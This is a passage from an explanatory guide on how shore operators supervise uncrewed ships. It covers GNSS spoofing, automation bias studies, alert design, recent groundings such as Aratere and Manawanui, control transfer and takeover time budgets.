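The ship's next action depends on its other sensors. If radar has tracked the boat, the ship may still avoid it, but it may apply the wrong rule if the camera has misclassified the boat. If radar has missed it too, the planner will not steer the ship to avoid it. Operators should look at the plain video as well as the boxes, especially when visibility falls. Boxes that flicker or labels that keep changing are a sign that the system is near its limits. Steady boxes are weaker evidence that the system is working well, because an object the software has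 missed has no box.

### Data that someone has altered

A cyberattack can change correct data after it leaves the sensor, or change a stored route, an alarm limit or the ship's recorded draught. The altered value can pass every range check, and the attacker may also have changed the value the operator would normally compare it with. One way to find such a change is to compare the reading at the sensor with the value the planner is using. If they differ, something between the two has changed the data.

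Designers can protect messages with authentication, which lets the receiving system check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it. This does not help if the sender is compromised or if a sensor has measured a false signal, so a GNSS position based on spoofed signals can still pass the check.

Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones, in *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*, cite a finding that 31% of maritime professionals reported a cyberattack in the year to October 2024. The figure covers the whole maritime industry, so it does not show how often attackers corrupt navigation data. Their definition of a cyber incident includes accidental errors, which suits training because an operator who finds a false position has to keep the ship safe before anyone knows whether an attacker or a loose cable caused it.

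The possibility of an attack affects which evidence the operator should trust next. If several unrelated values go wrong together, the operator should check them by a means that does not use the same network, such as a radio call to a nearby ship. The operator should also record the readings before restarting anything, since a restart may erase evidence of what happened.

### What is known about the 2025 casualties

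The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah, on 10 May 2025. The day before, UK Maritime Trade Operations, which passes security warnings to merchant ships, had said that several vessels in the Red Sea were reporting GPS interference lasting hours. Schuler reports that Steve Bomgardner of the tracking company Pole Star Global concluded from the data that false signals had given the crew a wrong position. Windward had already reached a similar conclusion. Bomgardner called the interference jamming, although false signals of this kind fit the definition of spoofing.

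The shipping company MSC has not publicly confirmed the cause of the grounding, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. The outside analyses rely heavily on AIS tracks, which show the position the ship transmitted but not which screen the officers were watching or whether they compared it with the radar. Interference is a likely cause, but an official investigation would need the ship's own recordings to establish it.

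The evidence is weaker for the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn, which collided and caught fire in the Gulf of Oman on 17 June 2025. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* describes the interference affecting ships in the area at the time, and Lloyd's List also reported interference to Front Eagle's AIS. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* cites a sharp right turn by Front Eagle and AIS plots that show the ships turning towards each other. But these plots depend on GNSS, so interference could have distorted them too.

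The UAE's energy ministry, however, attributed the collision to a "navigational misjudgment" by one of the vessels, Al Shouk (2025) reported. This was an early finding and drew no link to electronic interference, according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025). Front Eagle's owner, Frontline, called it a navigational incident unrelated to the regional conflict, and gCaptain reported that the Joint Maritime Information Center supported that assessment. Frontline has an interest in how the collision is explained, and a false position could have led to the misjudgement. But interference in the area is not evidence that it caused this collision, and trainers should not present it as the cause.

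Rosco Poplar and Marco Polo make better exercises than the 2025 cases because investigators published detailed timelines of what the screens showed and what people did. The 2025 cases are still a good reason to practise. In October 2025, MSCIO, an EU naval reporting centre, noted fewer reports of GNSS problems but warned masters not to trust the drop. False positions can also occur far from any conflict. ATSB's *Marine investigation reports* lists an investigation into a "position display error" on the ferry Spirit of Tasmania 1 in October 2026.

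### Checking the ship's data from shore

A remote operator should first know which receiver feeds which display. Marco Polo's AIS had its own working GPS receiver, so the Swedish rescue centre could see from the ship's AIS track that it was aground. When the centre called, the master replied that the chart display showed 30 metres of water. The master realised that the display was wrong only after the centre called again and asked for a position check on a paper chart. On Rosco Poplar, the AIS shared the faulty receiver, so people ashore saw the same false position as the people on the bridge.

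When that position finally jumped, the shore traffic centre's software gave a grounding alert. The operator saw several symbols for one ship, assumed the centre's software had failed, and started to investigate. The ATSB found that the operator began calling the ship 17 minutes after the alert and took another six minutes to reach it. A strange display ashore can come from a fault on the ship, so an operator should check the ship before the software.

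A cross-check also needs an independent measurement. About ten minutes before the pilot noticed the red light, Rosco Poplar's second mate checked the position using the distance and bearing of a lighthouse. But the mate took both values from the chart display, which had calculated them from the false position, so they agreed with it. A distance measured by radar would have exposed the error.

The table lists checks that an operator can make from shore and the faults that can defeat them.

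| Check | What can make it fail |
|---|---|
| Compare two GNSS receivers | Interference that reaches both, the same software fault, or a switch that feeds both displays from one receiver |
| Lay the radar image over the chart | No land in range, or an error in the chart |
| Measure radar distances to two charted landmarks | Choosing the wrong landmark |
| Compare the depth with the chart and tide | A flat seabed, or an echo sounder that is off |
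| Compare GNSS course and speed with the compass and speed log | An unknown current, or an error in the compass or log |
| Take a camera bearing of a lighthouse | Poor visibility, or a heading error |
| Watch for two charted marks to line up on camera | Poor visibility, or choosing the wrong marks |
| Ask a traffic centre for the ship's position | An answer based on the ship's own AIS |

The two radar distances are especially useful because they need neither GNSS nor a compass. In the slow-drift example, the ship is 600 metres south of its displayed position after ten minutes. A lighthouse charted 2 miles south of that displayed position is only about 1.7 miles away on radar. If the radar distance is accurate to 60 metres, the operator could detect the drift after a minute or two. A traffic centre with its own radar can provide a similar check, but the operator has to ask for a radar position.

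How often an operator needs to check depends on the distance to danger. If a shoal is 200 metres from the track and the drift is 1 metre per second, the ship could reach the shoal in 200 seconds. A check every ten minutes would come too late, while a check every minute might leave enough time to turn. An operator with several ships cannot check every minute for long, so on such a stretch the ship needs an automatic comparison with radar.

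The operator also has to confirm that each check is available before relying on it. Before the icebreaker Nuyina grounded off Heard Island in October 2025, its crew had switched off the navigational echo sounders to keep them from interfering with a survey sonar. The sonar showed the depth on a separate screen, but the depth was not sent to the chart display, so the display could not use it to raise an alarm, according to The Maritime Executive's *Switched Off Navigation Sounders a Factor in Nuyina Grounding, Says ATSB*. An operator ashore cannot use a reading that appears only on a screen aboard an uncrewed ship.

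## Noticing a failure from shore

Measuring two distances by radar can reveal a false position within a minute or two, but the operator has to think of doing so while the screen looks normal. Competent people often don't, and psychologists were studying this problem long before ships had remote operators.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process can make the tasks left to people more difficult. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms don't work. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for its effects, as the cargo ship's track controller does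 when the compass is two degrees out. When the operator has to take over, the situation is unusual and the operator is out of practice. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems, in which people rarely intervene, may need the largest investment in training.

Later research supports much of this. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in 2010 and found that people check automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts did this as well as beginners, and simple practice did not stop it. *On Your Watch*, an analysis of the Royal Majesty grounding, adds that automation delays the consequences of an error, and therefore the chance to notice it.

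The half-hour limit is less certain. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) asked 32 people to supervise simulated vessels from shore and intervene after either 5 or 30 minutes of passive monitoring. The longer wait affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. In an earlier version of the paper, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that monitoring time mattered in combination with time pressure. A normal watch lasts at least four hours, so the experiment provides little evidence of how alert an operator will be near the end of one.

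### Trusting a compass that drifts

In a doctoral thesis at Newcastle University, *Transition towards autonomous shipping*, Chan (2024) tested 50 cadets and junior officers on a simulated ship's bridge. In one 20-minute exercise, the rudder moved 7.5 degrees to starboard. In another, the gyrocompass drifted by 3 degrees a minute and the autopilot followed it, so the ship turned while the heading display still showed the ordered course. Participants also had paperwork to do, as they would on a real watch.

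Forty-five of the 50 reacted to the rudder fault, but only 15 reacted to the drifting compass, 8 of them before an off-track alarm sounded. Half of the qualified officers missed the drift. The fastest person took 213 seconds to react. Many who reacted steered back to the correct course by hand and then returned control to the autopilot. The ship would have started to drift again unless they had also selected the backup compass.

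*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) describes a similar test with 30 qualified officers and 30 cadets who had at least a year at sea. The compass drifted by only 1 degree a minute, and 18 of the 60 noticed the drift, 9 of them before the alarm. Eight switched the autopilot to the second compass, and only three completed the whole diagnosis, which included asking the engineers to test the steering gear. This appears to be the second simulator study from Chan's thesis, so the matching 30% detection rates are not independent confirmation.

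Chan attributes the missed drift to complacency and a bias towards trusting the automation. That is plausible, since trusting it usually causes no harm. If a compass fault occurs once in 1,000 watches, an operator who never checks the compass will get through 999 of them without a problem.

But the two faults also differed in how much evidence they produced. The radar showed the ship turning when the rudder moved, whereas the heading and radar displays made the course look steady when the compass drifted. Some of the gap between 90% and 30% may therefore come from the displays rather than from people's attitude to automation. In the 2025 experiment, people who missed the fault scored slightly higher on questions about the ship and its surroundings than people who noticed it, although the difference was not statistically significant. Operators can know what the screen shows and still be wrong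 about the ship, so telling trainees to trust the automation less is unlikely to help unless they also learn which independent measurement to check.

### Losing track of the mode and the feel of the ship

An operator makes a mode error by acting as if the system were in one mode when it is in another. Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, looked for lessons for shipping in the June 2018 crash of a Watchkeeper, an uncrewed British military aircraft.

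The aircraft touched down at an airport in Wales, but its landing system did not sense the ground. The system aborted the landing and started to climb for another attempt. An alert appeared on one of the crew's displays, but the crew were watching the video feed, which showed the aircraft leaving the runway and then grass beneath it. They believed it had landed on the grass. Four seconds after the automatic abort, the pilot ordered a manual abort and got no response. Two seconds later the pilot cut the engine, and the aircraft fell from 40 feet.

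All five people in the control station, including an instructor and a spare pilot, missed the alert. The video was misleading partly because the camera had turned to face backwards, which protects it during landing. Earlier flights had also strayed from the centreline at that airport, so the drift looked normal at first.

Lynch and colleagues reconstructed the crew's decisions from the official accident report with the help of four experts. One accident cannot show how common such errors are, and ship operators usually have more than six seconds to act, but the same mistake could happen at sea. For example, an operator might see on camera that the cargo ship isn't turning away from another vessel and take over, unaware that the planner is already set to slow the ship instead. A good habit is to read out the current mode, and what the ship will do next, before giving any order. The display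 should show both beside the video.

The lack of physical cues ashore, which Lynch (2025) discusses in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, also makes it harder to notice that the mode or the display is wrong. On Chan's simulated bridge, 70% of participants missed the drift even though they had two cues that a shore centre may lack: a view of the ship's wake and a magnetic compass that clicked as the ship turned.

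The problem appeared in early trials too. *From desk to field* describes tests for the research project MUNIN in which four master mariners and a ship's engineer supervised uncrewed vessels from shore. The tests exposed gaps in the operators' awareness of the situation. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, a study with six participants, found problems even though the researchers assumed that the technical components were reliable. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe warns that operators who rarely intervene may also lose "ship sense", the feel for how a ship behaves.

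Some cues can be sent ashore. Lynch and colleagues mention a proposal to recreate engine-room sound so that remote engineers can diagnose failures better. An owner who tries this should test whether it helps engineers find faults, because the added sound could also distract them.

### How long a takeover takes

After noticing a problem, the operator has to understand it and gain effective command. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners how long they need to do this when a junior officer calls them to the bridge. The captain has not been watching the ship, so the call resembles a request for help from an automated system.

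The captains' estimates averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine situations, including the walk to the bridge. Some estimated as much as 10 minutes for emergencies. More experienced captains did not report shorter times. For their most stressful call, the captains remembered taking an average of 3.1 of the 8.1 minutes available.

These are memories from crewed ships, not measurements. An operator already at the desk should be quicker. Wróbel and colleagues cite studies with times of about 20 seconds or more for someone in the control room. However, a remote operator may need extra time to work out which ship has the problem, and an uncrewed ship has no officer aboard to explain it.

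Veitch and colleagues gave participants either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. Each person first took control when the automation signalled for help, then had to detect a second event without a signal. They performed worse with 20 seconds. The participants were expert navigators and video-game players, according to Veitch's dataset for the experiment, and neither group was better overall. Like the Newcastle participants, they were not recruited as working remote operators, so owners should not treat any of these results as a performance standard for their own staff.

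In a silent failure, most of the delay can come before the operator starts to take over. The fastest participant in the 2025 compass experiment took 399 seconds to notice the drift. If an owner's safety case allows three minutes for the operator to respond, the owner should specify whether that time starts at the fault, the alert or the moment the operator notices. Otherwise, operators could appear to meet the limit in an exercise that starts with an alarm, yet miss it by several minutes in a silent failure.

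### How many ships one person can watch

Veitch and colleagues found that people performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a student thesis from Leiden University, divided 13 participants into groups watching one, three or six vessels. Groups of four or five people are too small to establish a safe limit on the number of vessels.

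An owner can still work out when a number is clearly too high. Suppose the operator checks each ship in turn. If there are *N* ships and each check takes time *c*, a fault that starts just after a check can remain unnoticed for about *Nc*. The operator then needs time *r* to understand the problem and act. If the ship reaches danger at time *T* after the fault begins, the arrangement works only if

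*Nc* + *r* ≤ *T*

Suppose a proper check takes 90 seconds and the response takes 3 minutes. If a fault would put the ship in danger after 10 minutes, one person can watch at most four ships. If the fault would put it in danger after 5 minutes, the limit is one. The formula assumes that every check finds the fault and that the operator does nothing else, so the real limit will be lower.

The table applies the same 90-second check to a position that drifts by 1 metre per second. The last column assumes that each ship independently needs about ten minutes of the operator's full attention once every eight hours.

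| Ships | Longest gap between checks | Position error by the next check | Chance that another ship needs help during a ten-minute intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 minutes | 90 metres | None |
| 3 | 4.5 minutes | 270 metres | 4% |
| 6 | 9 minutes | 540 metres | 10% |

Two problems are much more likely to occur at once if they share a cause. GNSS jamming can affect every ship in the same area, and a faulty software update can affect a whole fleet. An operator who is steering one ship by hand can't check the others, so the centre needs someone ready to take them over. Owners should limit the number of ships per operator based on area and task, and allow fewer near land, in heavy traffic or when a ship is already in a degraded state.

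### Alerts, and the failures that don't raise them

Chapter 13 of IMO's MASS Code is devoted to alert management and has one section on principles and another on autonomous or remote operations and functions. According to IMO's older standard for alerts on a ship's bridge, one lost GNSS signal can trigger separate alerts from the receiver, the chart display, the radar and the AIS. The standard therefore calls for a central system that presents alerts consistently, avoids redundant sounds and messages, and shows only the information needed to assess the situation.

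A shore centre has to do this for several ships at once. For the cargo ship, a useful alert would name the ship first, then the failed input, what the software is using instead, how long that will remain safe and what the operator has to do. If the operator does not respond, the alert should go to a second person. The alert should also stay visible after someone silences it, because silencing it does not fix the fault.

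People learn to ignore alerts when there are too many. DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, a study by Danish accident investigators of how crews use electronic charts, describes crews responding routinely and passively to alerts that come often and seem irrelevant. Accident investigations have also found that crews had disabled alarms.

Even an accurate monitor can cause this. Suppose software compares the radar coastline with the chart once a minute and wrongly reports a mismatch in 0.5% of comparisons. Over an eight-hour watch, it produces an average of 2.4 false alerts per ship. If a real heading fault occurs once in 100 watches, only about one alert in 240 is genuine. If the software waits for two mismatches in a row, and the errors are independent, nearly half of the alerts are genuine, but they arrive a minute later. The improvement would be smaller in practice because rain can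 spoil several comparisons in a row.

Good alert management does not help operators notice the start of a silent failure. A later alert may warn of a consequence, such as the ship leaving its track, but the Newcastle experiments show that it can prompt few people to react. In Chan's rudder exercise, 19 of the 24 people who had not yet reacted did so after the off-track alarm sounded. In the compass exercise, the alarm prompted only 7 of the remaining 42. In the 2025 experiment, it prompted 9 of 51.

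One likely reason is that the alarm contradicted a heading display that still looked correct. The 2025 participants had also heard other alarms every five minutes. A message such as "Radar coastline rotated: compare compasses" would give the operator more information than "Off track", but the software can only produce it if it makes the comparison.

The captains in Wróbel's survey had similar trouble with alarms. In 37 of their most stressful calls, they rated the bridge alarms effective in 18, partly effective in 8 and ineffective in 11. They rated the junior officer's explanation effective in 27 and ineffective in one.

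### Displays that might help

A transparency display shows what the automation has detected, what it plans to do and why. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) tested four versions with 34 navigators and 16 traffic situations. The versions showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. More information improved the navigators' understanding without increasing their mental workload. But when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned. The researchers warn designers to be careful about using such displays in situations where time is short.

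*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that includes the experiment, also describes the longer project behind these displays, which involved observations and interviews with 11 navigators and design workshops with five. The evidence for transparency is therefore better than the evidence for most other remedies, but it comes from people interpreting traffic situations, not finding faulty sensors during a long watch.

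Another approach is to explain a manoeuvre by comparing it with an alternative. The planner in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) penalises each possible route for collision risk, breaking the collision regulations, and changes to course and speed, then chooses the route with the lowest total penalty. The display shows the factor on which that route has the biggest advantage over an alternative. For the cargo ship, it might show that turning to starboard leaves 0.8 miles between the vessels, while holding course leaves only 125 metres.

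Four experienced deck officers liked the explanations, especially for encounters with several vessels. In simple encounters, the planned route was often enough, and extra text could add to their workload. In one encounter with two oncoming vessels, three of the four still rejected the planner's manoeuvre because they wanted to communicate with the other ships. The officers watched videos they could pause. Jose and colleagues collected the officers' opinions and decisions but did not measure how quickly or well the officers supervised.

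The simulated planner also received the exact position of every other vessel. If the radar produced a ghost target, the same display could show a sensible reason for avoiding a vessel that doesn't exist. To expose that mistake, the display would also have to show which sensors support each track and how old their data is. A reasonable design would always show the mode, the next action and the state of the inputs, and show the reasoning on request.

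*Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, a concept paper from the Norwegian university NTNU, proposes a quick-orientation screen that opens automatically when an alarm goes off. The screen is meant to give an operator who has been watching other ships just enough information to understand this one. The captains' preference for a colleague's explanation over an alarm suggests that it should show what has happened, what the ship is doing about it, what is nearby and how much time is left. The paper does not test whether the screen helps operators respond faster. Like the full view in the SEAMLESS project, the screen won't open if a failure triggers no alarm, so operators should be able to open it themselves and use it for routine checks.

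The same paper proposes running a copy of the ship's control software in the shore centre. While the link works, the copy receives the ship's data. If the link drops briefly, the copy keeps running and shows what the ship is probably doing. For the cargo ship, it might show the start of an avoiding turn that the operator can no longer see. The picture will become less accurate over time and will not include any vessel that the ship detects after the link fails, so the display should label it as a prediction.

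A copy could also reveal some faults on the ship. If both programs have the same inputs but order different rudder angles, one of the computers may have failed or someone may have altered its settings. But a copy that receives the same wrong heading will order the same wrong rudder angle, so the centre still needs a separate program to check the compass against the radar coastline.

### Whether training can cure a monitoring problem

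There is a good case that training can't teach operators to notice failures from shore. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it. Half of the qualified officers in Chan's study missed the drifting compass despite their training and time at sea. Fewer vessels, more time and a decision-support system improved performance in Veitch's experiment, but a trainer controls none of these.

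The 2025 Newcastle experiment found that the content of a five-minute training video could make a large difference to whether participants detected the fault. But even in the group that did better, half missed it. Participants also went straight from the video to the simulator, so the result does not show whether the benefit would last until a night watch several months later.

The reply is more convincing when training comes with a better display and a limit on workload. An operator can learn to compare the radar coastline with the chart, but needs a display that makes the comparison easy and few enough ships to have time for it. Some evidence supports each part, but the studies described here did not test all three together on working remote operators. For now, an owner should not treat an operator as a reliable safeguard against a silent failure just because they have completed a course.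 A ship that could be in danger before the next check needs an automatic comparison, or a dedicated operator if one could notice the failure quickly enough.

Where there is time, the trainer can turn passive watching into a task. For example, the operator might measure two radar distances every 15 minutes, compare them with the chart and record the differences. A slow drift may become visible in this record. But the checks can also become an empty routine, like the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty.

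## Taking the ship back to manual control

An operator who finds a fault in time still has to take control of the ship. In 2024, two New Zealand ships ran aground while their crews were trying to steer and the autopilot still had control. Investigators found no evidence that a mechanical failure caused either accident. Both ships had several people on the bridge, so a remote operator is unlikely to find it easier to take control.

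### Two crews who could not get control back

On the evening of 21 June 2024, the ferry Aratere was leaving Picton on autopilot when an officer pressed a button to start a 3-degree turn. The ship had passed the point for that turn 36 seconds earlier, and the autopilot had moved on to the next turn, of 34 degrees, which would now take the ship ashore. According to TAIC, New Zealand's transport accident investigator, the master noticed after 31 seconds and ordered the helmsperson to take the wheel and steer hard to port.

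The helmsperson pressed the takeover button, but the autopilot kept control. Another officer tried the same button and the master tried a different console, also without success. Control could move between consoles only if their rudder orders were within 2 degrees of each other, and the autopilot was ordering starboard rudder while the wheel was amidships. Holding the button for five seconds would have forced the transfer, but nobody had taught the crew this. About 64 seconds after the master noticed the turn, the crew switched to two small levers connected directly to the steering system and the rudders moved to port, but the ship was aground 44 seconds later.

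The owner had replaced the steering controls a few weeks earlier and treated the new system as equivalent to the old one. The ferry then made 83 crossings without anyone discovering the difference, probably because routine handovers happen on a straight course, when both rudder orders are close to zero. The company has since developed steering guidance and training specific to the ship, according to TAIC's *Ferry grounding reveals risks when safety-critical upgrades overlook operational impacts*.

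The navy survey ship Manawanui was on autopilot and heading for a reef in Samoa on 5 October 2024 when its officers tried to turn to starboard, but the thrusters did not respond. The officers raised the power in steps from 40% to 100% and set the controls to full astern. But the autopilot kept the thrusters pushing ahead, so the ship sped up from about 6 knots to 10.7 and hit the reef 3 minutes and 12 seconds after the thrusters first failed to respond. The autopilot stayed on for almost ten more minutes. All 75 people aboard escaped, but the ship sank the next day, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025).

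NZDF points out that the first step in the ship's drill for a failed thruster was to take the ship out of autopilot. The crew would probably have regained control by following that drill, even though no thruster had failed. A good first step works for several possible causes, so the operator can take it before knowing the cause.

### The takeover in order

For the uncrewed cargo ship in the earlier examples, the procedure might be:

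1. Say aloud which ship has the problem and what it is. A colleague can then look after the operator's other ships, and may have seen something that contradicts the diagnosis.
2. Choose between leaving the ship in its fallback state, taking over and making an emergency stop. An operator who takes over by reflex may pull the ship out of a state that was keeping it safe.
3. Confirm which station holds control, because orders from any other station should have no effect.
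4. Read the mode, rudder angle and thrust before accepting control. If the rudder is 15 degrees to starboard and the operator's own control is at zero, the transfer may fail, or the rudder may swing back to zero in the middle of a turn.
5. Take command at the simplest level the problem calls for. Simpler levels depend on fewer sensors but take more of the operator's attention.
6. Give one clear order and check that the ship obeys it, first by the rudder or thruster and then by the rate of turn or speed. If nothing happens, check the mode or move to a more direct control before asking for more power.
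7. Tell nearby ships and the master. Other vessels may be relying on the course the ship was following.
8. Record the times, alerts and readings, and what each order did.

A colleague can make the calls while the operator steers. If a collision is only a minute or two away, the full diagnosis and the written record can wait, but the operator still needs to check which station has control and which mode the ship is in. The check takes a few seconds, and an order that never reaches the rudder can waste all the remaining time.

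The operator should already know whom to call if a ship stops in the approach channel. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026) reports that the US Coast Guard recommends that operators of uncrewed vessels notify the local Captain of the Port, the officer responsible for port safety, before operations begin. Doing so gives the control centre a contact before anything fails.

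### Fallback state, takeover or emergency stop

If the ship is holding position safely in open water, the operator should usually leave it there and look for the cause of the failure. Taking over makes more sense if the ship is still heading for danger, is blocking a channel, or has entered a fallback state that depends on the failed input.

Manual control can also be worse than the fallback state when the operator has no usable camera or radar picture and must steer from memory, or when the picture arrives late. If a slow link delays the picture by 20 seconds, a ship doing 10 knots is about 100 metres ahead of where the operator sees it, and a ferry coming the other way at 20 knots has covered about 200 metres. The two are then about 300 metres closer than they appear on the screen, which in a harbour could be the entire distance shown.

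Even an up-to-date picture can contain too much for operators to follow. CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number*, from a confidential reporting programme for seafarers, describes an uncrewed vessel and its support boat leaving a fuel jetty just as a crowd of yachts came in. The team could not keep track of all the yachts, and neither vessel had room to manoeuvre. CHIRP advises, "If the picture isn't clear, don't move." This works well for a vessel that is still alongside, but one already in a narrow channel may have to keep moving.

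Without a data link, nobody ashore can take over. The ship follows its own link-loss settings while the operator warns other vessels and arranges help. If orders still reach the ship but no picture comes back, the operator can sensibly do no more than order a fallback state that suits the ship's last known position.

Designers use the term "emergency stop" for different things. On one ship, the button may cut power to the propellers, while on another it may order full astern or start a fallback response. None of these stops a ship quickly. Aratere was doing 13 knots when the master ordered full astern. After 51 seconds, it had covered roughly 300 metres and was still doing about 8 knots. A ship that only loses power travels further and steers badly. An emergency stop is the right choice when the thrust is the danger, such as when a thruster is out of control or someone is in the water near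 a propeller.

A stopped vessel is also an obstacle to other vessels. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled, and another ran into its side while officials were trying to fix the software. Jeans, who reported the accident for Reuters, also described an earlier one in which a boat on tow suddenly accelerated. A person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the first boat adrift as the second approaches at high speed. The Navy and both builders declined to comment, so this explanation rests on one unnamed source. Whatever the cause, a centre that stops one vessel should immediately check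 where its others are heading.

### Who has control

Section 16.5 of the MASS Code covers override, which means taking over functions under autonomous or remote operation. IMO expects this to be possible from any location that can control navigation. Override mechanisms should be simple to operate, independent of the systems they control, and able to give control immediately. Under section 8.7, operators should also have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation and assume responsibility.

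A system can meet the first requirement and fail the second. For example, a button may transfer control in one second to a person who needs another two minutes to understand the situation. IMO gives no figure for "ample", so the owner has to calculate one for each stretch of the route.

Section 18.2.5 covers transferring control between stations, centres and the ship. Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and displays ashore and on board should show which one is in control. The transfer should not cause a loss of control and should still work during a failure or emergency in the centre.

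Aratere's 2-degree rule presumably existed to stop the rudder from jumping during a transfer of control, but it also blocked an urgent takeover. A better design copies the current rudder order to the new station at the moment of transfer, so that the two always match. The trainer should ask the builder for every condition that can block a transfer, then have someone try a transfer while the automation is holding the rudder well over. The trainer can also deliberately freeze the autonomy software and use the override, because the ship won't respond if the override signal passes through the frozen computer.

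In the UK government's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework*, the MCA scheme described earlier, trainees practise transferring control between stations (item 3.03) and between centres, including a back-up centre (3.04). They pass if they follow the procedure and no vessel system goes out of control during the transfer. Under item 3.01, they also test the controls before departure, arrival and vessel operations. But a test alongside, with the rudder at zero, would not have found Aratere's problem.

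A spoken handover helps too. The person giving up control states the ship's name, mode, heading, speed and nearest traffic. The person taking over says "I have control" only when the display confirms the transfer.

CHIRP notes that a remote operator can control only one vessel at a time, although a master may command several. IMO wants stations that handle several ships to be able to pass a ship's alerts to another station. After an emergency alarm, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over. A new master needs enough time to understand the situation before taking responsibility, so a centre should avoid changing masters during an emergency.

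### The ladder of control

Operators can take over part of the steering and leave the rest to the ship. Each lower level of automation uses less software and usually one fewer sensor. The table shows a typical arrangement, with middle and lower levels that follow the steering modes TAIC describes on Aratere.

| Level | What the operator orders | What the ship's controller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Route following | An approved route | Position, heading and speed, plus radar, AIS and cameras if it also avoids traffic |
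| Waypoint | One point to steer for | Position and heading |
| Course | A direction over the ground | Heading, and movement over the ground from GNSS |
| Heading | A compass direction | Heading |
| Rudder angle | An angle, such as 10 degrees to port | Measured rudder angle |
| Direct rudder movement | "Port" or "starboard" for as long as the operator holds the lever | No navigation sensor |

The last two levels, combined with direct thrust orders, form the simplest manual mode left to the operator and do not depend on the autonomy stack. Direct rudder movement also works when the measured rudder angle is wrong, as long as the lever bypasses the controller that uses that measurement.

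An operator should step down only as many levels of automatic control as the fault requires. If GNSS is giving a false position, the route, waypoint and course levels are unsafe, but the ship can still hold a heading. If the compass has frozen, heading control is unsafe too, and the operator has to use the rudder directly until they have selected the second compass and checked it.

At lower levels of control, the controller needs fewer sensors, but the operator needs a clearer view of the ship's movement and surroundings. An operator giving direct rudder orders has to see the ship turning, judge when to stop the turn and watch for traffic. By this stage, the collision avoidance system has often stopped steering the ship, even if it still shows a recommended route. The operator should find out before the voyage at which level of control this happens.

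When the link is slow but the compass works, heading control is usually safer than direct rudder control. A heading controller on board reads the compass and corrects the rudder many times a minute without using the link. If a heading order arrives three seconds late, a ship at 12 knots travels about 20 metres before it starts to turn, and the controller then steadies it on the new heading. With direct rudder control, the same delay affects every correction.

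### How much time there is

Suppose the cargo ship and another vessel are approaching head-on, each at 12 knots. The time available for the takeover is

*t* = (*D* − *d*)/*V*

where *D* is their distance apart when the operator notices the problem, *d* is the distance at which the ship has to start turning, and *V* is the closing speed. At 24 knots, ships 3 miles apart meet in 450 seconds. If the turn has to start at 1 mile, the operator has 300 seconds. An operator who notices at 1.5 miles has only 75 seconds.

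A budget for the takeover might look like this. The owner should replace the figures with times measured in its own centre.

| Part of the takeover | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Understand the encounter and announce it | 90 |
| Check the station, mode, rudder and thrust | 20 |
| Take control and send the order | 15 |
| See the ship start to respond | 25 |
| Reserve for a failed attempt and a second method | 60 |
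| Total | 210 |

In 210 seconds, the ships close by 1.4 miles, so the operator has to notice the problem at 2.4 miles or more. Without the reserve, the distance is 2 miles, but the reserve is worth keeping because Aratere's crew needed about a minute to find a control that worked. The 210-second total is close to the 2.9 minutes that the captains in Wróbel's survey estimated for an emergency.

At 1.5 miles, the operator doesn't have enough time under this budget even to understand the encounter. If the takeover still takes 150 seconds, the ships will be half a mile apart when the turn begins. If the cargo ship then needs 30 seconds to turn 30 degrees to starboard and the other vessel does nothing, the two would pass roughly 150 metres apart, compared with about 400 metres if the turn had started at 1 mile. Slowing down gains little time, because even if the cargo ship could drop to 6 knots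 instantly, the ships would take 100 seconds instead of 75 to close to within 1 mile of each other.

The master should therefore approve in advance, for each stretch of the route, a first action to take when a problem is discovered late. In open water, this might be to order a heading 30 degrees to starboard and diagnose the problem afterwards. The same order could put the ship aground if the water on that side is shallow.

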